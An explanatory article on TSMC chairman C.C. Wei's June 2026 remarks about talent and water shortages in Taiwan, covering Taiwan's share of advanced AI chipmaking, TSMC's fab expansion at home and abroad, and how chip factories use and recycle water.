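# TSMC's shortage of talent and water in Taiwan: C.C. Wei's June 2026 remarks and what they mean for AI chips

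## What C.C. Wei said in Pingtung on June 12, 2026

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufacturing chips that other companies, such as Nvidia, design and sell. On June 12, 2026, its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, spoke at a groundbreaking ceremony in Pingtung, a largely rural county at the southern end of Taiwan. It was raining heavily, and Wei said he was pleased because a month earlier he had been wondering whether TSMC would need water trucks. He added that talent was still the company's greatest shortage. Reuters reported both remarks in a story that AsiaOne published as *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan* (2026). The remarks matter beyond Taiwan because the island makes most of the advanced chips used to run artificial intelligence (AI).

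A foundry is a company, like TSMC, that makes chips to other firms' designs. Its factories are called fabs, short for fabrication plants. A fab builds many chips at once, layer by layer, on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, which is then cut into separate chips. Each generation of the technology is called a process node and is named after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre), such as 3 nm or 2 nm. A smaller number means a newer node, but the number long ago stopped matching the size of any particular part of the chip. An advanced chip is one made on a recent node, but people draw the line at different nodes, so a figure for "advanced chips" is hard to interpret without knowing which nodes it counts. Advanced packaging comes after the wafer stage and places processor and memory chips very close together in a single unit. AI chips need it because they move so much data between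 processor and memory. TSMC's main packaging method is called CoWoS.

### A zone for suppliers

The groundbreaking was for a semiconductor supply chain zone, not a new TSMC fab. The zone covers about 28 hectares in the Pingtung Science Park and is the first of its kind in Taiwan. TSMC planned it and will have the final say on how companies use the land, according to Yeh and Chung's *Industry’s need for water, electricity will be met*. The first seven tenants, all suppliers to chipmakers, are Marketech International, Desiccant Technology, Third Enterprise, Power Solutions Unlimited, Mega Union Technology, Taiwan Puritic and Scientech. Marketech integrates factory systems and Desiccant treats volatile organic gases, according to Focus Taiwan's *Pingtung breaks ground on Taiwan's 1st semiconductor supply chain park* (2026).

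A photo caption in SETN's *台積電強勢進駐屏東！魏哲家親簽「金鏟」 加持動土* (2026) counts TSMC among the seven companies moving in. This is probably a mistake, since Yeh and Chung name seven firms without TSMC, and Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC and seven suppliers broke ground together. The SETN article also reports that Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, described the zone as the first supply chain zone built around "plant facilities", the trade's term for the systems that supply a fab with such things as clean air, water, gases and power. Companies there are to design this equipment, build it in modules, store it and ship it worldwide.

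Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council, the county government and TSMC had launched the Pingtung supply chain cluster on May 19, 2025, according to Taiwan Today's *NSTC kicks off semiconductor supply chain cluster in Pingtung* (2025). Chen and Chen's *TSMC builds new fab supply chain hub in southern Taiwan*, in the trade publication DIGITIMES, reported that TSMC opened the site that September for suppliers to start building. TSMC is building its own new southern plants elsewhere. A month after the Pingtung ceremony, the council's head, Wu Cheng-wen, said the company would build three more advanced packaging plants in Chiayi, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park* (2026).

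### The speech

Wei had postponed a trip to the United States so he could attend the ceremony. He opened by saying that the heavy rain made him very happy. "Just last month, I was still wondering: What should we do about water?" he said, in Reuters' translation. He had wondered whether to bring in water trucks. Reservoirs in the drier south usually fall over the winter, and rain in the week before the ceremony had only begun to refill them.

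FTV News' *Pingtung Science Park breaks ground on chip supply chain zone* (2026) gives this passage in both Chinese and English, and includes a short sentence missing from the Reuters report, 我們一直都準備啊 (roughly "we're always prepared"), which makes the remark much calmer. Wei was talking about a standing contingency plan that he had thought of activating, and none of these reports describes TSMC actually calling out a truck. He was also joking, saying he had mistaken the thunder for firecrackers arranged by the organisers and marvelling at how far firecracker technology had come.

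Wei then said that President Lai had told him of a "grand plan" to connect Taiwan's reservoirs, and that he would therefore no longer need to talk about shortages of land, water or electricity. Connecting reservoirs would create no land and do little for the power supply, so Wei seems to have been complimenting his host, perhaps with some teasing. *魏哲家揭賴清德「全台缺電」解套計畫* (黃, 2026), a report on the speech for the news site ETtoday, has a headline about solving an island-wide power shortage, which overstates what Wei said.

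Wei then spoke about talent, and the English and Chinese reports of his remark differ. AsiaOne quotes him as saying, "We may face shortages, but what we still lack most is talent." 黃 quotes him as saying 「但我還是缺人才」, "but I still lack talent". The summary in *透露總統提遠大計畫 魏哲家：不用再講土地水電會缺* (2026), from Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA), likewise says only that TSMC is still short of talent. Focus Taiwan, the agency's English service, is milder still, calling a talent shortage a potential obstacle to Taiwan's industrial development.

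The Chinese wording means that TSMC will still be short of people even if the government delivers enough land, water and power. Only the Reuters wording makes talent the scarcest of the four today. That may well be accurate, since Wei's comments were broadcast live on Taiwanese television and the two lines could be separate sentences from one speech. Still, among these reports, the word "most" appears only in Reuters. In both versions, talent is the shortage that Wei expected to last, while rain had eased the water shortage and the president had promised to fix it.

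Wei did not say how many people TSMC lacks, and in these accounts he does not blame the shortage for any delay in making chips. Eight days earlier, after the company's annual general meeting, he had told reporters that customers wanted more chips than TSMC could supply. "We are trying not to become the bottleneck," he said, according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*. TSMC was speeding up its expansion in response, and it would need people to run the new plants. But he attributed the tight supply that day to demand, which he called "insane" for 2026, and his remarks in Pingtung do not change that explanation.

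Wei was also optimistic, saying that demand for semiconductors would keep growing and that Taiwan would remain the most important place for them. He gave the government some of the credit, for providing enough land, water and power, according to a machine translation of the Central News Agency's report, *TSMC Chairman Reveals President's Grand Plan* (Li, 2026). The translation gets Wei's name wrong, so its exact wording deserves little weight, but the general point fits the rest of the speech.

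### What he asked of Pingtung

Along with his remark about talent, Wei asked the Pingtung County Government to raise the county's population and expand its educational capacity, so that enough local young people would be available to TSMC and its suppliers. AsiaOne described the request as a call to train more workers and keep people in the county.

That is a lot to ask of Pingtung. Su Ching-chuan, an opposition legislator running for county magistrate, said in a campaign speech in September 2026 that the population had fallen from 910,000 to a little over 770,000 in 28 years and was still falling by 6,000 a year (朱, 2026, *蘇清泉登記出征拚翻轉屏東 籌組縣政顧問團打造福利交通教育新藍圖*). Su blamed the party that has governed the county throughout. That charge is partisan, since falling births and rising deaths, which Su also mentioned, would have caused much of the decline under any party. Su also complained that many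 school classes had started the new term without a teacher, which, if true, bears directly on the second half of Wei's request.

Magistrate Chou Chun-mi said at the time of the ceremony that industrial upgrading should let Pingtung's children come home to work, or stay, according to CNA's *台積電率供應鏈進駐屏科 周春米：屏東孩子返鄉工作* (2026). Wei was looking to the county for workers, while Chou hoped the industry would bring them back. Both could turn out right, but the scale is modest. The head of the science park's bureau expects about 5,400 jobs and NT$36 billion in annual output once the site is complete, SETN reported. That is slightly fewer jobs than the number of residents the county loses each year, on Su's figures. The suppliers in the zone will also be hiring from the same pool of young people as TSMC, though the company plans a training centre as part of the development.

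### The "five shortages"

Wei's list of land, water, electricity and talent would have sounded familiar to a Taiwanese audience. Executives in Taiwan have long complained of "five shortages" (五缺), which are those four plus labour. Labour means enough workers for factories and construction, while talent means engineers and others with special training. The phrase covers industry in general as well as chipmaking. It was in use by 2015, when the Chinese National Federation of Industries, a leading manufacturers' association in Taiwan, put it in its annual white paper.

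Lai, who spoke after Wei, promised to lead his government in meeting all five of the industry's needs: water, power, land, manpower and talent, according to the summary in CNA's *屏科專區動土 總統：會滿足產業所需水電土地等需求* (2026).

On water, he said that the Pearl Chain plan, the government's programme of pipelines between regions and reservoirs, was almost complete. *President Lai Attends Groundbreaking for Pingtung Science Park Semiconductor Supply Chain Zone* (Li, 2026) is the fullest account in English, though it is another machine translation. In it, Lai adds that a link between Kaohsiung and Pingtung is under way and that Pingtung has plentiful groundwater. He also pointed at the downpour and asked how Taiwan could be short of water. One wet afternoon doesn't show that Taiwan has enough water. Lai made a better argument, and conceded more, when he said in the same speech that the difficulty lies in retaining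 water, distributing it and using it efficiently. A place can have heavy rain and still run short if it cannot store the water until the dry months or move it to the factories.

On power, Lai cited live data from Taiwan Power Company, the state utility, which he said consistently show an operating reserve of 20 per cent. This means that available generating capacity exceeds current demand by 20 per cent, so a grid serving 30 gigawatts of demand would have 6 gigawatts to spare. The figure describes the grid today, whereas Wei was talking about the future. Lai also said the government would keep building power infrastructure.

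Lai said that land was not a problem either, and that the government had provided 1,305 hectares for science parks over the past ten years. The new Pingtung zone is equal to about 2 per cent of that area. Li said companies that could not find a site could bring their case to the government, which would deal with each one individually.

Of Lai's answers, the one on talent matched Wei's request least closely. Wei had asked for more people in Pingtung and more places to train them. Lai talked mainly about foreigners, saying the government had relaxed its rules so that qualified people could come to Taiwan to work and was making work permits easier to get. Foreign recruits may well help TSMC, but they do not add to the number of local graduates, and the reports of Lai's speech contain no specific commitment on the county's schools or population.

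Lai repeated the general promise on September 21, 2026, at the groundbreaking for a Kaohsiung industrial park where suppliers will test chipmaking equipment and materials. He recalled the June groundbreaking with Wei. According to 謝 (2026), in *「大南方新矽谷」的關鍵拼圖！總統出席白埔產業園區動土典禮*, Lai said the government would arrange water, power, land and talent ahead of industry's needs.

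## How much of the world's advanced chipmaking is in Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but estimates of its share run from about two-thirds to more than 90 per cent. The highest figures are for AI. TSMC produces more than 90 per cent of the advanced logic chips (which do calculations, unlike memory chips, which store data) used in AI servers, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, a newsletter article on the company's results for early 2026. The article gives neither the node at which a chip counts as advanced nor the name of whoever compiled the figure, so it is better read as "nearly all" than as a measurement.

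The figure is also for TSMC rather than Taiwan, though for now the two are nearly the same. TSMC's only plant abroad that makes chips at 7 nm or below is its first Arizona fab, which makes 4 nm chips and which Digitimes describes as smaller and demonstration-focused. All of TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm wafers still come from Taiwan, because its first 3 nm fabs abroad will not open until 2027 and 2028.

### Why the estimates differ

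The best-known estimates of Taiwan's share are from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, and the Boston Consulting Group. They count capacity, the number of wafers that fabs could process if they ran full, and use 10 nm as the cutoff for advanced logic. They put Taiwan's share of the world's advanced logic capacity at 92 per cent for 2019 and, in a 2024 report, at 69 per cent for 2022. South Korea had the rest in both years. TSMC was expanding fast over that period, so a change in counting probably explains some of the fall.

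The market research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of foundry revenue at around 70 per cent in 2025. The similarity to the 2022 capacity figure is a coincidence. TrendForce's figure measures revenue rather than wafer capacity, includes old nodes as well as new ones, and excludes chips that companies make for themselves.

The share of chipmaking that counts as advanced depends heavily on the cut-off. TSMC defines advanced technology as 7 nm and below, which brought in 77 per cent of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The share rose to 79 per cent in the third quarter, according to 张雅琦's *台积电法说会* (2026), a report for the financial news site Wallstreetcn that includes a Chinese translation of the October earnings call. With a cut-off of 5 nm, the third-quarter share would be 69 per cent,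 and with a cut-off of 3 nm, only 41 per cent.

Taiwan's share of the world total generally rises when "advanced" is limited to newer nodes, because few companies can make the newest chips. Measuring by revenue instead of capacity also raises Taiwan's share, because TSMC's newest wafers are expensive and its advanced fabs are busy, while a capacity measure counts idle production lines the same as full ones.

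AI processors mostly use 5 nm technology or newer, so it is plausible that Taiwan makes 90 per cent of them. For advanced chips in general, "at least two-thirds" is a safer estimate, though it is based on capacity data from 2022.

### The steps an AI chip passes through

Making the wafer is only one step in producing an AI chip, and Taiwan's role varies from step to step.

Chip design happens mostly in the United States, at companies such as Nvidia and AMD, although both have large operations in Taiwan. President Lai said in September 2026 that Nvidia spends more than NT$3 trillion (about US$95 billion) a year there on investment, goods and services, and that AMD had expanded its research and development investment to more than NT$300 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's chips link global partners, strengthen supply chain* (2026). Most of Nvidia's spending presumably pays for manufacturing.

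Taiwan dominates wafer fabrication, and almost all of its advanced capacity belongs to TSMC. The other big Taiwanese foundry, United Microelectronics, makes older types of chip.

Advanced packaging is at least as concentrated in Taiwan. TSMC does most of its CoWoS work there, with help from Taiwanese packaging companies, and has no packaging plant of its own running in Arizona. AI processors fabricated in Arizona therefore generally have to be shipped across the Pacific to be finished. Wei told investors in July that a shortage of packaging capacity at TSMC was limiting his customers' growth, and that he welcomed a rival technology that might ease the shortage.

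Memory is the exception. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips, that AI processors use. The third supplier, Micron, is American but has large memory plants in Taiwan, where Lai said it had invested over NT$1.4 trillion. A long stoppage in Taiwan would therefore leave much of the world's high-bandwidth memory without processors to go with it.

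Taiwanese companies also build many of the finished servers. Wang reported that Wei named Hon Hai, Asustek and Wistron among the firms behind the island's AI industry.

### TSMC's sites in Taiwan

TSMC's fabs in Taiwan lie along the west coast, from Hsinchu in the north to Kaohsiung in the south. The table shows where the company makes advanced chips and where it is adding capacity. The table excludes fabs that make only older chips.

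| Area | Advanced production so far | Capacity being added |
|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu (north) | 2 nm, from late 2025 | More 2 nm |
| Taichung (centre) | 7 nm, from 2018; packaging | A fab for A14, the generation after 2 nm |
| Chiayi (south) | Packaging site, under construction since 2024 | Three more packaging plants, announced in July 2026 |
| Tainan (south) | 5 nm, from 2020; 3 nm, from late 2022; packaging | 3 nm fabs due in the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028 |
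| Kaohsiung (south) | 2 nm, from late 2025 | More 2 nm |

TSMC also has packaging plants at Longtan and Zhunan, both in the north. The dates for the 2 nm lines and the new Tainan fabs come from 张's translation of the October call. The Taichung entry is less certain because it relies on what the local science park's administrators said in 2025, although TSMC itself expects to begin volume production of A14 chips in 2028.

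Most of the new sites in the table are in the drier south; the exceptions are Taichung and Hsinchu. TSMC is putting both new 3 nm fabs in Tainan and the three new packaging plants in Chiayi, and splitting the 2 nm expansion between Kaohsiung and Hsinchu. Wei said in July that TSMC was building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years but gave no breakdown by site, so the south's exact share is unclear.

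TSMC probably already earns more than half of its wafer revenue in southern Taiwan. Tainan is the main site for its 5 nm and 3 nm production, and those two generations accounted for 61 per cent of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, although a little of that came from Arizona. Kaohsiung's 2 nm output is adding to the south's revenue.

### Spending and construction times

TSMC started 2026 planning to spend between US$52 billion and US$56 billion on plant and equipment. It raised the budget in July to between US$60 billion and US$64 billion and left it there in October, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported. Between 70 and 80 per cent of the budget is for advanced process technologies, which is roughly US$43 billion to US$50 billion if total spending is at the midpoint of the range. Another 10 to 20 per cent covers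 packaging, testing, mask making and other items. The published figures do not break spending down by country.

Spending will probably keep growing. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, would not give a figure for later years, but he said spending over the next three years would be well above that of the past three. Analysts' average forecast for 2027 is US$75 billion, according to 张, and the bank UBS expects US$90 billion.

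Most of this money will not produce chips for years. In Taiwan, a fab typically takes two to three years to go from groundbreaking to volume production. TSMC broke ground on its 5 nm plant in Tainan in January 2018 and began volume production there in 2020. Construction times abroad have varied more. TSMC's first Japanese fab took a little under three years, and its German one will take more than three if it opens on time.

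The second Arizona fab is the slowest case. In December 2022, TSMC announced that construction had started and that 3 nm production would begin in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). The date later slipped to 2028. In January 2026, TSMC brought it forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). The current target is the third quarter of 2027, nearly five years after work began.

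Wei often gives a longer figure that includes research, which can begin well before site clearing. He told investors in July that it takes more than five years to develop a technology and a product, prepare the capacity and reach high volume, and that A14 would take five to seven years.

TSMC can add some capacity faster than this. It is converting 5 nm equipment in Taiwan to make 3 nm chips and getting more wafers from its existing fabs. It also announced the second of the new Tainan fabs only in October 2026, about a year and a half before production is due, which suggests that work on a site or building was already well advanced.

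Equipment supply may also limit how fast TSMC can expand. Wei said in June that chipmaking tools were in short supply, Wang reported. Yet Huang told investors in July that TSMC did not "foresee any bottlenecks" in its expansion plans. He was explaining how the company works with toolmakers in advance, so his assurance is weak evidence about water or staff. In October he acknowledged that the supply of tools was tight.

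### The plants abroad

Arizona is by far TSMC's largest foreign project. The company announced a US$12 billion investment there in 2020 and had raised the total to US$165 billion by March 2025. It added another US$100 billion in July 2026, though news reports still often give the earlier total. The full US$265 billion will pay for 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

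When TSMC broke ground on the fifth phase of the campus on December 4, 2026, President Trump told the crowd that the investment had reached US$365 billion. TSMC confirmed that it was still US$265 billion, as reported in Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026). The White House still used the higher figure in a release the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026), but the company's figure is the better one to use.

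| Plant | Process nodes | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | Since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third to sixth fabs | 2 nm and newer | Around 2030 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | 12 nm and older | Since late 2024 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 3 nm | 2028 |
| Dresden, Germany | 12 nm and older | End of 2027 |

The 2030 date for the later Arizona fabs is the least certain in the table. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) attributes it to TrendForce and also reports that the first two packaging plants are due to open by 2028. Even before the July expansion, Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) reported that the construction timeline already ran beyond 2030. TSMC started early work on the fourth fab and the first packaging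 plant only in April 2026. Asked when TSMC would spend the extra US$100 billion, Wei said he had a plan but no firm schedule, since the pace would depend on the market and on customers.

The German plant will supply carmakers and industrial companies, and TSMC's first fab in Japan is expanding production of image sensors. Neither will add much to the supply of AI processors. The second Japanese fab could, because it will make 3 nm chips.

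Wei said in April 2025 that about 30 per cent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and newer would eventually be in Arizona. He was referring to the US$165 billion plan, so the share could end up higher, although TSMC has been adding fabs in Taiwan too. The fabs now in progress are split similarly. TSMC has nearly 20 under way worldwide, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, a summary of the October call. Thirteen, or roughly 70 per cent, are in Taiwan, and five or six are abroad. Some press reports say nearly 25, but that does not match the company's own breakdown. The fabs differ in size and include packaging plants, so these counts are only a rough guide to future output.

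In a 2024 report, the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group forecast a bigger shift, with Taiwan's share of world capacity below 10 nm falling to 47 per cent by 2032 and the United States holding 28 per cent. The forecast predates TSMC's two US$100 billion additions in Arizona, but also much of its latest expansion in Taiwan.

TSMC still faces water problems if it moves production to Arizona, since Phoenix is in a desert. The company broke ground there in August 2025 on a plant to treat the fabs' used water, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ground broken at TSMC Arizona industrial reclaimed water plant* (2025). TSMC says on its Arizona page that the plant should open in 2028 and allow the site to recycle at least 90 per cent of its water. The second fab is due to start production before the plant opens. Still, having fabs in both places spreads the risk, because Taiwan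 and Arizona would not necessarily have droughts in the same year.

### The argument over moving more production

TSMC has repeatedly told the Taiwanese public that it is not leaving. In March 2025, the month it announced its first US$100 billion addition to its Arizona investment, it held a ceremony at its new Kaohsiung fab. Co-chief operating officer Y.P. Chyn said the fab would add 7,000 jobs and that TSMC would keep expanding at home, according to Reuters' *TSMC affirms commitment to Taiwan with new domestic fab amid overseas expansion*.

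TSMC's strongest practical reason for staying in Taiwan is that most of its researchers and factory engineers are there. The two groups have to work closely together to raise the share of working chips on a new node, so the company starts each generation in Taiwan and takes it abroad later. It began making 3 nm chips in Tainan in late 2022 but will not make them in Arizona until 2027. By the time Arizona's 2 nm fabs are running, Taiwan should be making A14. Suppliers are another reason to stay, and Wei argued in June that no country could quickly catch up with Taiwan's network of AI companies.

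Cost is another reason, though a weaker one than it used to be. TSMC's first American venture, WaferTech, took four years to run normally, and its profit margins stayed 20 to 25 per cent below those of the Taiwanese fabs on identical products, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC overseas fabs*. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, later called his expectation of similar costs "extremely naive". Huang expects the plants abroad to lower the whole company's gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in the next several years, which TSMC can absorb with a gross margin of 66 per cent.

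President Lai told an American industry delegation in March 2026 that Taiwan's government would help companies invest abroad while keeping core technologies and research centres "rooted in Taiwan" (Taiwan's Presidential Office, *President Lai meets Semiconductor Industry Association delegation*, 2026). But TSMC plans a research centre in Arizona, so not all of the research will stay in Taiwan.

American officials who want more production moved out of Taiwan say the concentration itself is dangerous. Jacob Helberg, a senior official at the State Department, told a Taipei conference in September 2026 that "concentration without resilience is a vulnerability", as Focus Taiwan reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick talks more about jobs and bringing chipmaking back to America. In September 2025, he proposed that Taiwan and the United States each make half of the chips America needs. Taiwan's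 vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said her government had not agreed to this and would not.

TSMC's reasons explain why Taiwan is the quickest and cheapest place to make advanced chips, but they do not address the risk that a war, an earthquake or a severe drought could stop much of the world's supply at once. Those who want production moved are right that this would reduce the risk, but it would take years. Even a fab that TSMC starts now in Arizona is unlikely to produce much before 2029. American customers have had some success in speeding things up, as the second Arizona fab shows, and Wei said in October that TSMC had sent a team to assess sites in Texas.

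## How a chip factory uses water

A fab uses water to rinse wafers, carry away heat, and clean its intake air and exhaust fumes. TSMC's fabs in Taiwan took in about 132 million tonnes in 2025 (a tonne of water is one cubic metre). That is less than 1 per cent of the water Taiwan uses in a year, but the company takes 12 to 15 per cent of the public supply in the districts around its Tainan and Hsinchu fabs.

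### Making the water clean enough

Tap water would ruin a wafer, so a fab first turns it into ultrapure water, which contains almost no particles, salts or organic matter. Evoqua, which supplies purification equipment, divides the process into three stages. The first filters the water, removes chlorine with activated carbon and applies reverse osmosis, in which pumps force the water through a membrane that holds back most dissolved salts. The salts leave in brine, so making a tonne of ultrapure water takes more than a tonne of tap water.

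Next, ultraviolet light breaks up organic molecules, and membranes remove dissolved gases such as oxygen. Resin beads remove most of the remaining salts through ion exchange. They take up charged atoms and molecules (ions) and release hydrogen and hydroxide ions, which combine to form water. The last stage, polishing, repeats most of these treatments with finer filters shortly before the water reaches the tools.

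Engineers check for leftover salts by measuring how strongly the water resists an electric current, because pure water barely conducts. The theoretical maximum is 18.25 megohm-centimetres, and a 2015 industry guideline is more than 18.0, according to MKS's *Ultrapure Water for Semiconductor Manufacturing*. For advanced nodes, Semiconductor Engineering's *How Semiconductor Fabs Use Water* gives a stricter minimum of 18.2 and less than one part per billion of organic matter, or one gram in a thousand tonnes of water.

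Particles are harder to check because fabs making modern nodes must control those smaller than 10 nm, which instruments have long struggled to count. An older edition of ASTM's *Standard Guide for Ultra-Pure Water Used in the Electronics and Semiconductor Industries*, written when 20 nm particles were the concern, put the limit of optical counters at 50 nm, where they detected fewer than 5 per cent of particles. Fabs therefore rely on keeping the whole system clean as well as testing the water. Slava Libman, who runs the water company FTD Solutions, told Semiconductor Engineering that removing contamination from raw water is the easier part. Pipes, tanks and valves can add new contamination, and the ultraviolet lamps produce hydrogen peroxide, which harms production.

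### What bad or missing water does

A particle on a wafer can block part of a pattern or join two wires that should be separate. Metal ions can change the voltage at which a transistor switches, and organic residue can spoil the next layer. Zerfas writes in *What Are Some Principles To Ultrapure Water Quality Sustainability?*, an article about the water systems at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, that the more particles the water contains, the more end up on the wafer. Because one system supplies many tools, contaminated water can damage a lot of wafers before anyone notices.

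If the water supply is interrupted, etching chemicals keep removing material because there is no rinse to stop them, and the surface of a cleaned wafer starts to change if it is left too long. Bacteria can also grow in water standing in the pipes, so engineers have to flush and test the system before restarting. Zerfas estimates that a disruption puts millions of dollars of business at stake. An advanced wafer spends months in the fab, and a fault near the end wastes all the earlier work.

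### Cooling, scrubbing and sorting the waste

Nearly all the electricity a fab uses ends up as heat, and most of that heat leaves through cooling towers. Warm water runs down through moving air, a small part of it evaporates, and the rest cools. Removing one megawatt-hour of heat this way evaporates about 1.5 tonnes of water. Evaporation leaves salts behind, so operators regularly drain and replace some of the water.

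Evaporation during cooling can plausibly explain most of the water that TSMC does not return to rivers. Its 2025 annual report puts the company's intake, including sites abroad, at 151 million tonnes, and its wastewater came to about 98 million, which leaves 53 million tonnes, or roughly a third. The report's figures for renewable electricity and the share of the company's power it supplied imply total consumption of about 29 billion kilowatt-hours. Removing all the resulting heat by evaporation would take about 43 million tonnes of water, though some heat leaves in other ways.

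Fabs also use water to clean air. Exhaust scrubbers spray it through acidic and other harmful fumes before the exhaust leaves the fab, and similar equipment washes the air going into the cleanrooms. These jobs, like cooling, do not need ultrapure water, so they can reuse water that has already rinsed wafers.

Reuse depends on keeping different kinds of waste apart. Lightly contaminated rinse water is easy to treat unless it mixes with concentrated acid or dissolved metal. TSMC sorts its used liquids into 39 streams, according to its *2025 Sustainability Report*, including several each for acids, hydrofluoric acid, organic chemicals and the slurry from polishing wafers. It also turns waste sulphuric acid into a saleable product and copper-bearing liquid into copper bars. Water that it can't reuse goes through treatment on site and then at the science park's plant, which discharges it into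 a river or the sea.

It is less clear how much of the recycled water is used on wafers again. Rushikesh Matkar, of the water-treatment company Ovivo, told Semiconductor Engineering that chipmaking is still "for the most part, a single-pass industry", in which ultrapure water touches a wafer once and becomes wastewater. TSMC seems to reuse more of its water than that. It used 132.1 million tonnes of ultrapure water in 2022, according to the trade magazine Area Development, but took only about 105 million tonnes of tap water that year for all purposes. Recycled water probably made up most of the difference.

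### Why newer chips need more water

Each layer of a chip needs cleaning, and newer chips have more layers. Firrincielli (2023), of the Belgian research centre imec, counted 10 layers of metal wiring in a typical 28 nm chip and 14 at 5 nm. Very fine patterns may also need several rounds of printing and etching per layer, with cleaning after each round. Polishing, which flattens the wafer between layers, adds more rinsing.

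imec estimated in 2020 that these changes together make a 2 nm wafer need 2.3 times as much ultrapure water as a 28 nm wafer. In the same model, electricity use rises about 3.5 times, which also increases the need for cooling water. imec used data from its own fab and from equipment makers, but nobody was mass-producing 2 nm chips at the time, so the estimates rely on a forecast of how companies would make them. Water use per transistor falls with each new node, though imec found little further improvement at 3 nm and 2 nm.

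Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography has slowed the increase. It prints finer patterns in one pass, which removes some of the repeated printing, etching and wet cleaning (Rolin, 2022, *The Environmental Footprint of Si Chip Manufacturing*). Better cleaning recipes also help a little. Gallagher (2025) estimated in *Enabling climate aware process development for IC chip manufacturing* that improving a tenth of the wet steps in a 28 nm process would save 40 million litres a year at a fab making a million wafers, or 40 litres a wafer.

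Measured figures for individual nodes are scarce because chipmakers report totals for the whole company, according to Rolin's *The environmental impact of IC chip manufacturing* (2025). One exception is a figure from the credit-rating agency S&P, cited in VCPost's *Water Shortage Is Potential Price-Hiker for Chipmakers* (2024). TSMC's water use per unit rose by more than 35 per cent when it moved to 16 nm in 2015. Part of that rise may have come from starting up new production lines rather than from the node itself.

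TSMC reported shipping the equivalent of 15 million 12-inch wafers in 2025, which works out to an average water intake of about 10 tonnes per wafer. That average covers old and new nodes, cooling, offices and fabs that had barely started production. A 2 nm wafer presumably needs more.

### TSMC's water use since 2021

TSMC's water use in Taiwan rose 108 per cent between 2015 and 2020, to 70.6 million tonnes, according to *From Silicon Shield to Carbon Lock-in* (2022), a study of Taiwanese electronics manufacturers. By 2025 it had nearly doubled again, to 132 million tonnes. Of that, 109 million was tap water and almost 24 million was reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater that TSMC buys from outside plants.

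The table's figures come from the sustainability report, except for the last column, which is total tap water divided by litres per layer. A "layer" here means one patterned layer on a 12-inch wafer, so a finished wafer counts as many layers. The subsidiaries are mostly abroad.

| Year | Tap water, Taiwan fabs (million tonnes) | Tap water, subsidiaries (million tonnes) | Litres of tap water per layer | Process-water recycling rate | Implied output (million layers) |
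|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 76.1 | 6.7 | 119.9 | 85.4% | 690 |
| 2022 | 96.8 | 7.8 | 137.3 | 85.7% | 760 |
| 2023 | 92.5 | 8.5 | 176.4 | 90.3% | 570 |
| 2024 | 94.6 | 14.6 | 161.0 | 88.1% | 680 |
| 2025 | 108.9 | 18.2 | 153.3 | 86.2% | 830 |

Water savings have not kept up with growth in output. Between 2021 and 2025, output rose by about 20 per cent, but tap water use rose by 54 per cent because each layer took 28 per cent more water. This improved somewhat in the last year, when output grew by 22 per cent and tap water use by 16 per cent. The figure per layer also doesn't include all the extra water newer chips need, because a wafer with more layers needs more water even if the amount per layer stays the same.

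Much of a fab's water use is fixed. In the 2023 chip slump, output fell by about a quarter, but tap water use fell by only 3 per cent. Cleanrooms need cooling and clean air even when they hold few wafers, and the ultrapure water has to keep moving. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* likewise blamed unsteady use of the company's capacity for a missed water target in 2024.

TSMC attributes its 2025 figure mainly to new fabs. Seven new sites or phases, including the 2 nm fabs in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung and the first Arizona fab, used about 20 per cent of its tap water while they prepared for full production. TSMC says that without them the figure would have been 122.3 litres per layer, 13 per cent below its 2010 level but slightly above the company-wide figure for 2021.

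That adjusted figure may also be too low. Subtracting 20 per cent of the water and leaving output unchanged gives almost exactly 122.3 litres, so either the new fabs made almost nothing or TSMC excluded their water but counted their wafers. The first explanation is hard to accept in full, because the first fabs in Arizona and Japan had been in volume production since late 2024. However, the 20 per cent is a rounded number, so this calculation is approximate.

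The explanation about new fabs is still broadly right. TSMC's *Alliance for Water Stewardship (AWS) Report* compares nine of its older sites in Taiwan with their base years, usually the first year of mass production. Water use per layer had fallen by 65 per cent at one Tainan fab and 46 per cent at a Taichung fab, as one would expect if fabs waste water while starting up. But it had risen by 51 per cent at another Tainan site and 34 per cent at one in Hsinchu, so fabs do not always use water more efficiently as they age.

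The water-saving projects TSMC added in 2025 saved 6.7 million tonnes, mostly by recycling more wastewater and getting more usable water out of reverse osmosis. The company's total water use still rose by 22 million tonnes.

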